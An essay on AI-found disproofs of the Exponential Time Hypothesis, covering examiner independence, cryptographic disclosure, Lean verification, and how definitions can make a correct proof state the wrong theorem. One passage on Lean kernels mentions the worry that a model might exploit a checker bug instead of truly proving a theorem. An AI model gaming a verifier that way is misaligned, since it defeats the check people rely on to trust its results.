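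Free subscriptions also do not include the private model that found the October results. The examiners can study the proof line by line, but they can't run the model again to see how often it fails, whether it would find the same argument twice, or how it would handle a slightly different problem. Unlike a laboratory result, a proof doesn't need to be repeatable to be valid, so this does not weaken the theorem. It does limit what outsiders can learn about how such proofs are found, because they depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that its model worked with no human input.

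In July OpenAI had said that its strategy was to give researchers capable tools and let them pursue the questions they know best, rather than try to solve all the problems itself. One of its examples was a proof in theoretical computer science that Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye developed with GPT-5.5 Pro and then checked and refined themselves. Those three chose the question and understood the answer by the time they had it. By October the company was choosing thousands of problems itself, and researchers were getting the answers afterwards.

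The shepherds can be defended on the grounds that bias could do little damage to the mathematics. Anyone can read both ETH papers. A computer has checked OpenAI's proof, a competitor reached the same theorem independently, and two academics found simpler ways to prove it within days. An examiner biased for or against OpenAI could not have made a false proof pass all these checks or a correct one fail them. Independence matters more for questions with no formal answer, such as whether the company gave enough credit to earlier researchers, whether its write-up is good enough, and how much of the remaining work it should pay for.

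The physics committee is the best evidence on those questions. OpenAI chose its members too, yet they publicly reported that the company's formal theorem was too weak and that it had given credit poorly. They have also offered to assess other people's work on Yang–Mills theory. This suggests that shepherds picked by a company can be frank about it, at least when they are eminent and have little to gain from its approval. A younger researcher without a permanent job would find this more awkward.

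Douglas and colleagues want a professional society to host the debate on delays. A fairly simple improvement would be for such a society to choose the shepherds too, so that a company would hand over a result without choosing who examines it. Having a society choose would be slower than making a few phone calls, and in the meantime somebody would have to keep the result confidential or else publish it straight away. For most theorems, publishing straight away seems better.

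### When a proof could break a code

That rule is hardest to apply to cryptography. Williams told TechCrunch that among his first questions to Dan Roberts, who leads research at OpenAI, was whether the company had checked if the disproof affected any cryptographic systems. An attacker can often write the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem, with the key's unknown bits among the variables, so a sufficiently fast 3-SAT algorithm would find the key. Even a moderate improvement could matter, because engineers choose keys just long enough to make the best known attack infeasible.

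Williams said that OpenAI had checked and was fairly confident that nothing was broken. A formula that describes an attack on a real cipher might have thousands or millions of variables, far too few for the new algorithms to help. But Williams doubts that OpenAI's algorithm is the best possible, so someone will have to check again whenever a better one appears.

He had to ask it before publication, when only the company and the few people it had told could answer. If the answer had been yes, posting the proof for everyone at once, which worked so well for ETH, would have been dangerous, because attackers would have received the method on the same day as the people who had to replace the broken systems. Security researchers usually tell the people responsible for a system first and publish after those people have had time to repair it. A short, fixed delay like the one the physicists wanted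 makes much more sense here than it did for Yang–Mills theory, since early publication could do harm.

By early December the companies had findings of this kind. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

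Restricting the findings is reasonable, but it removes most of the protections that made the ETH release trustworthy. O'Donnell could not have simplified a proof he wasn't allowed to see. Outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses are as limited as the companies say, or whether the companies have warned everyone who depends on the affected systems. The US government is also an awkward choice as the main outside party, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. A few cryptographers from different countries would be a better equivalent of the three examiners, if they had access to the findings and were free to say publicly whether the companies are handling them well.

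Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argues for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), but opposes slowing the research down because, she says, nobody can count on discoveries staying inside one country or a few companies. The ETH disproof supports her, since two rival companies' models found an algorithm on the same day. If a weakness in a widely used code is just as easy to find, keeping it secret gives cryptographers some time to replace the code, but they can use that time only if someone tells them which code to replace.

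## If a computer has checked the proof, what is left for people to verify?

Lean has checked every step of both disproofs of ETH. People still have to confirm that the theorem in each Lean file means that 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm. No program can settle this alone, because it depends on what people intended. For ETH the job is fairly small, and outsiders did most of it within two weeks.

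### What Lean's checker guarantees

A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem and a proof. The definitions fix what words such as "clause" and "running time" mean, and the theorem, or formal statement, uses those words. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, each applying one of a small number of logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel works properly and accepts the file, the theorem follows from the definitions and Lean's basic axioms, whoever wrote the proof and however long it is.

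To be sure of a theorem in a journal, a reader has to follow the whole proof. Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was only 129 pages long, but experts needed months to verify it. If a proof is written in Lean, the reader has to check only the formal statement and the definitions behind it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems when it formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Nobody has to read the proofs in those lines, and the statement of the theorem itself fits on a single line.

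The kernel that checks the proof is also a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious ones for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen a model try this unless asked to.

The usual protection against a kernel bug is to run the same proof through several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, describes four extra kernels that now come with Lean, including con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. Claude also proved in Lean that con-leche's checking method is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, though not in the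 compiler that turns it into a working program. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports that volunteers have rerun both ETH proofs through independent checkers. It is therefore very unlikely that the result is wrong because of a kernel bug.

Lean's axioms also go slightly beyond those of ordinary mathematics. They are as strong as standard set theory plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when this extended set theory can. The failure of ETH can be written as such a statement. Someone could in principle reject the large infinities, but it is hard to see why a method for counting the solutions of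 finite formulas would need them.

### How a correct proof can prove the wrong theorem

Suppose someone wants to define 3-SAT in Lean. A formula is a list of clauses, and each clause should have at most three entries. The author means to type "≤ 3" but types "< 3" instead:

```
def IsThreeSAT (f : Formula) : Prop :=
  ∀ clause ∈ f, clause.length < 3
```

Every clause now has at most two entries, so the problem is 2-SAT, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The algorithm starts by setting a variable a to true. If a clause requires that a is false or b is true, then b must be true, which may force a third variable, and so on. If this chain ends without a contradiction, the algorithm keeps those settings and moves on to the remaining variables. If it reaches a contradiction, the algorithm tries a as false, and if that fails too, the formula has no solution.

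The author can therefore prove in Lean that a polynomial-time algorithm decides every formula that satisfies IsThreeSAT. Every kernel will accept the proof because it is correct. But anyone who relies only on the definition's name will think the author has proved P = NP.

A reader who tests this definition on the puzzle about a, b and c with four conditions will find the mistake in a minute. The puzzle is a 3-SAT formula, but the definition excludes it because two of the puzzle's conditions involve three variables. Running more kernels would not reveal the mistake.

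In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files to show which checks catch which tricks. Three of them misuse definitions or types and pass every kernel. Only a person who reads the definitions will notice, for instance, that one file counts 1 as a prime number. The other tricks are easier to catch automatically. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes two files that add hidden assumptions, and rechecking exposes one that skips the kernel.

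Honest authors make this type of mistake too. In a self-audit of the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files that support its pages, but thirteen claims on those pages went beyond what the files proved. In research, the best example is OpenAI's first formal theorem about Yang–Mills theory, which had a valid Lean proof but was slightly too weak to establish what the company had announced.

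### What the two ETH files prove

OpenAI describes what its Lean proof covers in a short scope document. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, summarises it. The theorem concerns formulas in a standard encoding, with a fixed limit on the size of a clause. It establishes that a machine can count exactly the settings that satisfy such a formula, using a polynomial amount of memory. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is:

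2^O(n (log log n)^2 / √log n)

OpenAI's paper has log log n where the Lean theorem has (log log n)². The table shows how much this difference weakens the bound if the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2. A share above 1 means the bound is worse than brute force.

| Variables (n) | Exponent as a share of n, paper | Exponent as a share of n, Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
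| 2^(2^20) | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 2^(2^30) | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

The Lean bound takes much longer to become useful, but its share also goes to zero, so it still refutes ETH. OpenAI states the difference in the scope document. Novaknown correctly objects that the theorem OpenAI announced is not the one its machine checked, but the two differ only in the exact running time.

Novaknown also points out that OpenAI names nobody who compared the formal statement with the paper. By the next day, 27 October, an outsider, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien in Vienna, had concluded in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker but still subexponential bound. He did not judge the proof, but Lean had already checked that, and checking the statement was the part that most needed a person.

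Anthropic openly acknowledges how little people had checked when it published. In the README that accompanies the code, quoted by Novaknown, it explains that no machine can confirm that the formal statement matches the paper. It kept the file with the statement short so that readers could check this themselves. In an appendix, Anthropic says it knew of no person who had done so, and that "AI models, not a mechanical check, compared the Lean proof with the printed ...". On the preprint site Hexagon, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

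ETH is false as long as the formal statement is right, even if the printed proof doesn't match the Lean proof. A mismatch would matter to people who want to learn from the paper, because the paper would describe a different argument from the one the computer checked, and might contain a mistake.

Copies of the same model are least reliable when reviewing the formal statement, because a model that misreads a definition once may misread it again. The statement is also the easiest part for a person to check. The whole Lean proof may be far too long to read, but the statement is short, and its definitions concern puzzles and simple machines.

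### The step to an ordinary computer

People need to check the definition of running time most carefully, because it depends on what counts as a computer. Both papers use a model of an ordinary computer, which can fetch any item from its memory in one step. Both Lean proofs use a more basic theoretical machine. The machine in OpenAI's proof stores its data on a tape, like a Turing machine, which reads or writes one symbol at a time and then moves one place along.

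A small slip in this definition could make the theorem worthless. A Turing machine must have a finite number of internal states, which serve as its program. If the definition left out the word "finite", a machine could have a separate state for every possible formula, each with the answer built in, and could answer as soon as it had read the formula. Lean would then accept a proof that 3-SAT can be solved in little more time than it takes to read the formula, but the proof would be correct only for these impossible machines.

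If the definitions are sound, the result still holds when the tape machine is replaced by an ordinary computer. An ordinary computer can imitate a tape machine in little extra time by keeping the tape in its memory. Even when a tape machine imitates an ordinary computer, the number of steps is only raised to a fixed power. For example, cubing 2^g gives 2^(3g), and the 3 can be folded into the unspecified constant in the exponent. These arguments have been in textbooks for decades, but neither company had included the step in its Lean proof, so the papers relied on an informal argument for it.

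Carlos Toledo, who replicates proofs independently of both companies, pointed this out on 26 October. On 6 November he reported on the ETH discussion blog that he had checks closing the gap for both proofs, and a computer-checked time bound for the model of an ordinary computer. Alkan dates the outside researchers' work to 2–5 November and says it connects each company's own machine to a standard one.

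Toledo also published a list of what his checks leave open, which Novaknown reproduces:

- Some of the connecting steps are still in prose.
- The files he checked are modified copies of the companies' files.
- Claude agents wrote the connecting proofs.
- An AI reviewer, not a person, approved the library work.
- A person still has to judge whether the Lean definition of ETH matches the textbook one.

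Some of these gaps are more serious than others. It hardly matters that Claude wrote the connecting proofs, since the kernel checks those too. The modified copies are a little more worrying, because someone has to check that the changes did not alter the theorem, but a program that lists the differences makes this quick. Someone can formalize the prose steps in Lean when they have time. Only the last gap will always need human judgement.

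Totó Busnello, another volunteer, did some of that reading. He read both companies' formal statements by hand, but says he did not compare them with the papers. This omission matters less for whether ETH is true, because someone who knows the 1999 conjecture can see whether a formal statement contradicts it without reading either of the 2026 papers. Comparing the statement with the paper shows whether the company proved exactly what it announced, and OpenAI's extra log log n is relevant to that question.

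### How sure were the experts?

When the examiners began work on 26 October, they warned that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". Others quickly accepted the result. The next day, Cook (2026) stated it in his title, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. On 28 October, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". A 1 November post on the same blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), assumes that both companies' proofs are correct and goes on to other conjectures.

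Science also quoted Holger Dell of the IT University of Copenhagen, who was not involved, as saying that the result was clearly a major breakthrough. It quoted Russell Impagliazzo, an examiner and co-author of the conjecture, as saying, "As far as I'm concerned, this is not 100% certain." Alkan, who was quoting this by 7 November, adds that Impagliazzo called the result a shock and said most researchers had expected stricter versions of the hypothesis to be disproved first.

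One algorithm disproved both ETH and SETH. It was reasonable to expect SETH to be disproved first, because SETH is the stronger claim and so should be easier to refute. For example, an algorithm that solved k-SAT in 1.99^n steps for every k would have disproved SETH without disproving ETH.

Fortnow and Impagliazzo disagree less than their quotes suggest. Fortnow was telling readers what to assume, and the evidence was already good enough for that. Impagliazzo had agreed to examine the proof, and an examiner should not declare himself certain before he has finished. Someone could sensibly hold both positions by stopping work on theorems that assume ETH while still reading the proof line by line.

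By 28 November, the examiners had issued no report and set no date for one, according to Novaknown. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of the year. Novaknown concludes that no person has confirmed either proof. Even if this is true of the two original manuscripts, people can confirm that ETH is false in other ways.

Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass wrote the best proof for human readers so far, the simpler refutation that Cook reported on the same day. Their paper is 18 pages long, and they describe the proof as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore approaches and formalize their ideas, but say that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own. Specialists can check a paper of this length by reading it, so a reader who doesn't trust Lean, OpenAI or Anthropic can still find out why ETH is false.

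### Babai's error, and why Lean would have caught it

Novaknown cites a case in which experts missed a mistake for over a year. In November 2015, László Babai of the University of Chicago announced a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. He gave its running time as 2 to the power of a fixed power of log n, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. Fourteen months later, Harald Helfgott found a serious error.

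The algorithm still gave correct answers, but Babai had underestimated how long one part of it could take. His proof therefore did not establish the speed he had announced, although the algorithm was still faster than all earlier ones. Within days he changed that part and restored the original claim. Helfgott checked the repair, and the theorem stands.

Babai's result, like the disproof of ETH, concerns how fast an algorithm runs in theory, but he had no Lean proof. To write one, he would have had to prove his estimate for every part of the algorithm, including the part where his estimate was wrong. Lean's kernel could not have accepted the false step, so he would have found the error before he published. Lean would not have supplied the fix, but he fixed the error quickly once he knew about it.

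Babai could not realistically have used Lean or anything like it to check his proof in 2015. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours, and he supposes that a page of research takes twenty times as long, or 800 hours. At that rate, formalizing Babai's paper of eighty-odd pages would have taken one person more than thirty years of full-time work. By the same estimate, formalizing OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken 132,800 hours, but OpenAI verified that proof in Lean in 17 hours.

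The analysis behind the faster running time in OpenAI's paper could still contain an error like Babai's, because so far only human readers can vouch for it. If it is wrong, OpenAI's bound would be weaker by a factor of log log n in the exponent, but ETH would still be false. The faster bound would probably still hold, because Novaknown lists Anthropic's Lean proof as covering Anthropic's main theorem, which has the same running time.

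In 2013 Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that the first version had some issues and that the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. He believed he had fixed everything, but few people could check so much mathematics. A formal verification settled the matter on 10 November 2026.

Most errors that formalization finds are less serious. Quanta Magazine also reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Human referees had let these errors through, but all 96 were minor and correctable, and the theorem was still true. So Lean checks proofs more strictly than mathematicians have usually checked one another's, at least for the steps of an argument.

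### Which checks still need a person, and who could pay for them?

How long it takes to check a formal statement depends mostly on its definitions. The definitions for 3-SAT are elementary, and Szeider published his assessment the day after the release. For Yang–Mills theory, the definitions have to capture what physicists mean by a quantum theory, and five eminent physicists spent about a month on the material. Definitions are also difficult for the people who write them. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes formalizing one of the company's own papers. Claude wrote the proofs, while people spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds.

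People can do some of this work before anyone has a proof. For example, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced on 20 November, and that evening Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two independent kernels had accepted all 175,187 files of the proof. A program had also confirmed that the proof's five main theorems matched a formal statement that was already public, which was possible because both were written in Lean. People still have to agree that the public statement is right, but they only have to do so once.

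Computer scientists could do the same for the conjectures they now care about, starting with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the proposed replacement for ETH. If specialists agree on a Lean version now, a company that disproves it next year can't accidentally choose a definition that makes it easier to disprove. The examiners are well placed to organise this, and it would take much less time than reading another long proof.

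Papers without Lean proofs take much more work to verify, because someone has to follow every step. OpenAI's October release still had 419 of these. But models are quickly getting better at formalizing. Quanta Magazine reports that the work that took Anthropic 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem in September took 30 hours by November. Models may therefore formalize most of the backlog before people read it. The formalizations have to be good, though. In May, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks, and the results were full of errors.

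People still need to check that the formal statements match the original problems. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release's statements. If a specialist needs two days to check the statements in each of the 300 formalized manuscripts, the work would take 600 working days, or nearly three years for one person. At $1,000 a day, that comes to $600,000, or 4% of the Simons Foundation's $15 million effort. If specialists also had to check the proofs, at 40 days each, that would cost another $12 million. The two days and the 40 are guesses, but the difference is so large that better figures are unlikely to make checking the statements more expensive than checking the proofs.

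The best readers know both Lean and the field in question. Few people do, so it may be easier to pay a Lean expert and a specialist to work together. Volunteers were enough for ETH because it was famous and its definitions were simple. They are much less likely to come forward for an obscure result, so money would help most there. The companies should contribute, since their models produce the statements, but the foundation should choose the readers and pay them the same whatever they find. It could also offer a reward to anyone who later finds a mismatch, as software companies do for security flaws.

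## What does it take to understand a proof that no person wrote?

Someone who trusts Lean can be certain that ETH is false without knowing why. That is enough for a researcher who is deciding whether to start a paper that assumes ETH. But somebody has to know how the algorithm saves time, and where the saving stops, to work out whether the method works on other problems, whether a faster version is likely, and which of the remaining conjectures to worry about.

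The k × k clique problem, in which each of k rows must supply one member of a group who all know one another, shows the difference. The existence of a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT gives nothing new for this problem. Stefan Szeider studied the proof and tried its method directly on the rows. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports that this beats the old limit when only a few pairs of rows have strangers between them. The number of such pairs must be smaller than k√log k by a factor that grows with k. With 1,000 rows, k√log k is about 3,200 and there are 499,500 pairs of rows, so the method works only for networks in which almost everybody knows almost everybody. Nobody could have found either this partial success or its restriction just from Lean's confirmation that the proof is correct.

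### What readers found in the companies' papers

Novaknown, citing the journal Science, reports that the first version of OpenAI's proof was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The rewriting seems to have taken up nearly all the time between discovery and publication. At that pace, one team working every day would need more than ten years to rewrite the results on all 372 problems in the 6 October release.

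People worked on Anthropic's text too. According to the provenance statement on the preprint page, Anthropic's researchers improved the presentation together with Claude. The page labels the paper "Primarily AI-generated text".

Even the rewritten OpenAI paper does not give the size a formula must reach before the algorithm does anything other than try every setting of its variables. Szeider had to compute it from the paper's parameters. The version of the algorithm that reaches the announced running time is in an appendix, and it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

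In the interview that Сизов retells, Ryan Williams distinguishes routine parts of the proof from alien-looking ones, which is more useful than calling the proof "unreadable". Better writing can fix a badly presented routine step in days, but it may not help much with an alien-looking step, because readers have to learn an idea that connects to little they already know.

Williams also said the result casts doubt on many intuitions about how hard such problems are, and that every computer scientist should probably take the possibility that P = NP a little more seriously. How much more depends on why the algorithm works. If it exploits something special about short clauses, it is weak evidence about other problems. Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity that subexponential algorithms for everything in NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any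 fixed power of n, such as n^0.1. The exponent in the October papers eventually exceeds even n^0.99. Williams's doubts about the old intuitions seem to come partly from his expectation that better algorithms exist.

### The idea behind the algorithm

Both algorithms count a formula's solutions. This count is the sum of 2^n numbers, one for each true/false setting of the formula's n variables. Each number is 1 if the setting meets every condition and 0 if it doesn't. A quick way to compute the sum therefore solves 3-SAT.

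There are often much faster ways to compute a sum than adding its terms one at a time. Suppose we have two lists of 1,000 numbers and want to multiply each number in the first list by every number in the second except the one in the same position, then add up the products. Doing this directly takes 999,000 multiplications. But the answer also equals the total of the first list times the total of the second, minus the sum of the 1,000 same-position products, and computing it this way takes 1,001 multiplications. The shortcut includes the unwanted same-position products and then subtracts them.

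Anthropic's algorithm uses the same kind of cancellation on a much more complicated sum, where plus and minus signs make the unwanted terms disappear. According to Majdoddin, a single round reduces the exponent by only a constant factor, which would be consistent with ETH. The recursion disproves ETH because, with enough variables, the algorithm can run any number of rounds.

Repeating a small saving is an old technique. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers) with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this repeatedly to the blocks of larger n × n matrices lowers the time from n^3 to about n^2.81. Anyone can check Strassen's formulas in a few minutes by multiplying them out, but this doesn't show how he thought of them.

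Specialists therefore probably find the repetition in the October algorithms routine. The identities that produce the first saving are harder to motivate. Anthropic's 92 references include at least three works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which (ab)c can differ from a(bc). Someone looking for a faster 3-SAT algorithm would probably not have started with octonions.

Fortnow praised O'Donnell and Kintali for putting simplicity ahead of the best bounds in their follow-up proofs. Most people who want to know why ETH fails don't care whether the exponent contains an extra log log n, and giving up that precision allows a shorter argument that they can follow. Mazor and Pass credited ChatGPT with helping to write up their elementary proof, in the statement that Cook quotes.

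By 21 November the explanations had reached general readers. Siggy's blog post *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026) outlined the argument, following a graduate-level text. Siggy, who has a doctorate in physics, not computer science, had prepared readers three days earlier with a post about ETH in puzzles.

People who understood the proof also derived stronger results from it. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle (2026) improved Subercaseaux's bound for imitating a machine that always guesses correctly, replacing the factor (log log T)^3 in the exponent with log log T. For a machine that runs for T = 2^65,536 steps, with the hidden constants set to 1, Subercaseaux's exponent is 16T, which is worse than trying every sequence of guesses, while Strassle's is T/16. Strassle also proved that future improvements in 3-SAT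 algorithms will speed up the imitation.

Majdoddin found that Anthropic's recursion can also count the settings that meet exactly j clauses, for every number j. This disproves another conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis of Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. A known translation gives the same conclusion from either company's result, but neither company's paper mentions it.

### Which theorems are false, and which have only lost their support?

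Conclusions that rested on ETH can still be true even though ETH is false. But some of the more than 800 papers in Anthropic's count ruled out a fast algorithm that now exists.

One such problem is 3-colouring, which asks whether three colours are enough to colour the nodes of a network so that linked nodes always differ. The translation into 3-SAT gives each node three variables, one for each colour. One clause per node requires at least one of the three to be true. For each link and each colour, another clause forbids both ends from having that colour. No clause involves more than three variables, and n nodes need only 3n variables. The factor of 3 is absorbed into the unspecified constant, so 3-colouring also has a subexponential algorithm, which ETH had implied was impossible.

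In 2001, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane built translations in both directions between 3-SAT and several other problems, to show that if one of these problems takes truly exponential time, they all do. Because of the same translations, the speed-up for 3-SAT now also applies to the other problems. Gaspers (2026), in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, notes that it applies to Vertex Cover (choosing few nodes so that every link touches one of them) and Independent Set (choosing many nodes with no links among them).

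Computational Complexity lists two consequences of ETH for cliques, and only one of them has been disproved. ETH implied that finding the largest clique among n people takes exponential time in n. This is now known to be false, because swapping acquaintances and strangers turns a clique into an independent set. ETH also implied that finding a clique of a given size k takes time n raised to a power that grows as fast as k. This may still hold, but ETH no longer supports it.

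A search for ten mutual acquaintances among 1,024 people, for example, can be encoded in 100 variables, because ten bits identify each person. Brute force then takes about 2^100 steps. But a clause that prevents two particular strangers from filling two particular places in the group must include all 20 of their bits. Larger networks need longer clauses, and the October algorithms require a fixed limit on clause length. The other obvious encoding uses one variable for each pairing of a person with a place. This allows short clauses but takes at least 10,240 variables, so a 3-SAT algorithm would have to cut the exponent by a factor of more than 100 just to match brute force on the original search.

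Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir gave a faster clique algorithm in their November paper, *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. Brunner and colleagues report that on the k × k version it improves only the constant in the exponent. The limit that ETH supported is that the exponent of n must grow in proportion to k, and a smaller constant does not contradict that.

Adding one condition to a problem can move it from one group to the other. According to Gaspers, the speed-up for Vertex Cover does not evidently extend to Connected Vertex Cover, where the chosen nodes must also form one connected piece. Whether a link touches a chosen node depends on only two nodes, so a short clause can express it, but whether the chosen nodes are connected depends on all of them. A natural way to express connectedness is to number each chosen node by its distance from a starting point and require that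 each has a neighbour one step closer. That takes about log n extra variables per node. At n = 2^256, it multiplies the number of variables by more than 256, while the October algorithms, with their constant set to 1, only halve the exponent.

Somebody may still find a more efficient translation. Until then, ordinary exponential algorithms are the best available for such problems and are still worth improving. In Connected Dominating Set, the chosen nodes must be connected and every other node must be next to one of them. Gaspers lowers the running time for this problem from 1.8619^n to 1.6991^n among methods that use little memory. At 100 nodes, the refutation of ETH gives no speedup, while Gaspers's improvement reduces the number of steps by a factor of almost 10,000, ignoring smaller factors.

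### How the lost bounds can be repaired

Brunner and colleagues give a rule for finding the weaker limits that survive under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the 1990 conjecture that could replace ETH. Suppose a translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s, counting variables and clauses, into a problem of size about s^b. Then no algorithm solves that problem at size N in time 2^(N^(1/b − ε)), for any constant ε above zero. For example, translating a formula into a planar graph, which is drawn without crossing lines, squares the size, because s lines can cross about s^2 times and removing each crossing takes a few extra nodes. So b is 2, and the exponent is close to the square root of N.

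| Problem | Running time that ETH ruled out | Status of that limit | Running time that the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-colouring of n nodes | 2^o(n) | False | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Round trip through all n nodes of a flat map | 2^o(√n) | No longer supported by ETH | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k clique | 2^o(k log k) | No longer supported by ETH | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The first two limits lose very little. The third no longer rules out an algorithm that takes time 2^k, which would be much faster than trying all k^k choices. The rule can't distinguish k log k from k, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of k. If the logarithm was a paper's whole contribution, the repaired theorem is correct but no longer includes that contribution.

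The paper can then use a different assumption. Szeider proposed assuming that the k × k clique problem is as hard as it looks, and Molter notes that this also restores the old limit for finding k mutual acquaintances among n people. But this support is less convincing than ETH's was, because assuming that one clique problem is hard is close to assuming that another is. Brunner and colleagues describe a proposal by Xiaoyu Li to assume that no algorithm can divide the exponent by a chosen power of the logarithm of the formula's length. The October algorithms have already disproved this for powers below one half.

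Molter starts from a more established assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which means that no algorithm for finding k mutual acquaintances keeps the power of n in its running time fixed as k grows. Many old limits follow from earlier work under this assumption, and Molter proves seven more, six of them in the same form as before. These limits apply only to algorithms for which one can compute how large the input must be before a given saving begins. Almost any algorithm that someone writes down and analyses will probably meet that condition, so the restriction seems minor.

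Brunner and colleagues contrast their findings with a WIRED headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". They are right that most of the work in the old papers survives, because the translations are still correct and the new limits depend on them. But the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, and most researchers believed ETH before it was disproved. Brunner and colleagues end with a list of weaker assumptions to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is disproved too.

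This autumn, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) disproved another assumption like ETH. It concerned a version of the clique problem in which the basic relation holds among three or more people at once. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) concludes that limits proved without assumptions have become more important. Proving such limits for computers in general is far out of reach, so the paper studies restricted circuits, for which a proof is possible.

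### How much of the sorting could AI do?

A model could probably do the first pass. For each paper, it would have to find the assumption and the translation from 3-SAT, work out how much the translation increases the size, and apply the rule. A specialist could check most of the results quickly, since each depends mainly on one number. If each check took an hour, 800 papers would take 20 working weeks, compared with about 16 years if a specialist spent a week on each paper from scratch. Both times per paper are guesses. The work is also easy to share, because most of these papers have authors who know the argument and want to rescue it.

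In 2017 Pasin Manurangsi used ETH to show that it is hard even to approximate the densest group of k people in a network, meaning the one with the most acquaintances among its members. He revised the paper in a day, and on 27 October 2026 he posted a version that starts from a weaker hypothesis and reaches a slightly weaker conclusion.

But the rule alone is not always enough. For two of the problems in their table, Brunner and colleagues had to use a different translation from the one behind the old limit. They also recognised that the weaker hypothesis Manurangsi and others were proposing in late October, under two different names, was equivalent to one from 1990. A model that searches the literature could have found the 1990 paper and might have proved the equivalence too. Brunner and colleagues used GPT 6.1 Sol to look for related work, draft text, and develop and check details of proofs,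 but they attribute the main ideas to discussion among themselves.

In another case, a model supplied the main idea. *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space* (2026) gives a way to count groups of six mutual acquaintances in slightly fewer than the obvious n^6 steps, using very little memory. GPT-6 Astra found the main construction when the researchers asked it whether an earlier paper contained what they needed for such an algorithm. Even for a million people, the method saves only about a third of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the interest is theoretical. Still, the case is good evidence that models can do more than the clerical part of the follow-up work.

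The authors had picked the earlier paper and the goal, which narrowed the search a lot. Specialists still seem to add most by choosing questions like that and deciding whether a repaired theorem is still worth having. An easy test would be to give a model the papers behind Brunner and colleagues' table, without the table, and see whether it notices the two problems that need a different translation. If it does, there is little reason for people to do the first pass.

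### Who should write the explanations?

A company that publishes a proof has good reasons to explain it. It chose to publish, its staff can see how the model reached the proof, and human authors have to do the work of making their own papers readable. OpenAI calls its manuscripts raw research data, but the ten-day rewrite suggests that it doesn't think the raw version is good enough. Even after that rewrite, Fortnow sent readers to O'Donnell's paper first. O'Donnell knew what other complexity theorists already know, and he was free to prove less than OpenAI had announced. A company that wants credit for the best bound is less likely to publish a weaker theorem for the sake of a proof that is easier to follow.

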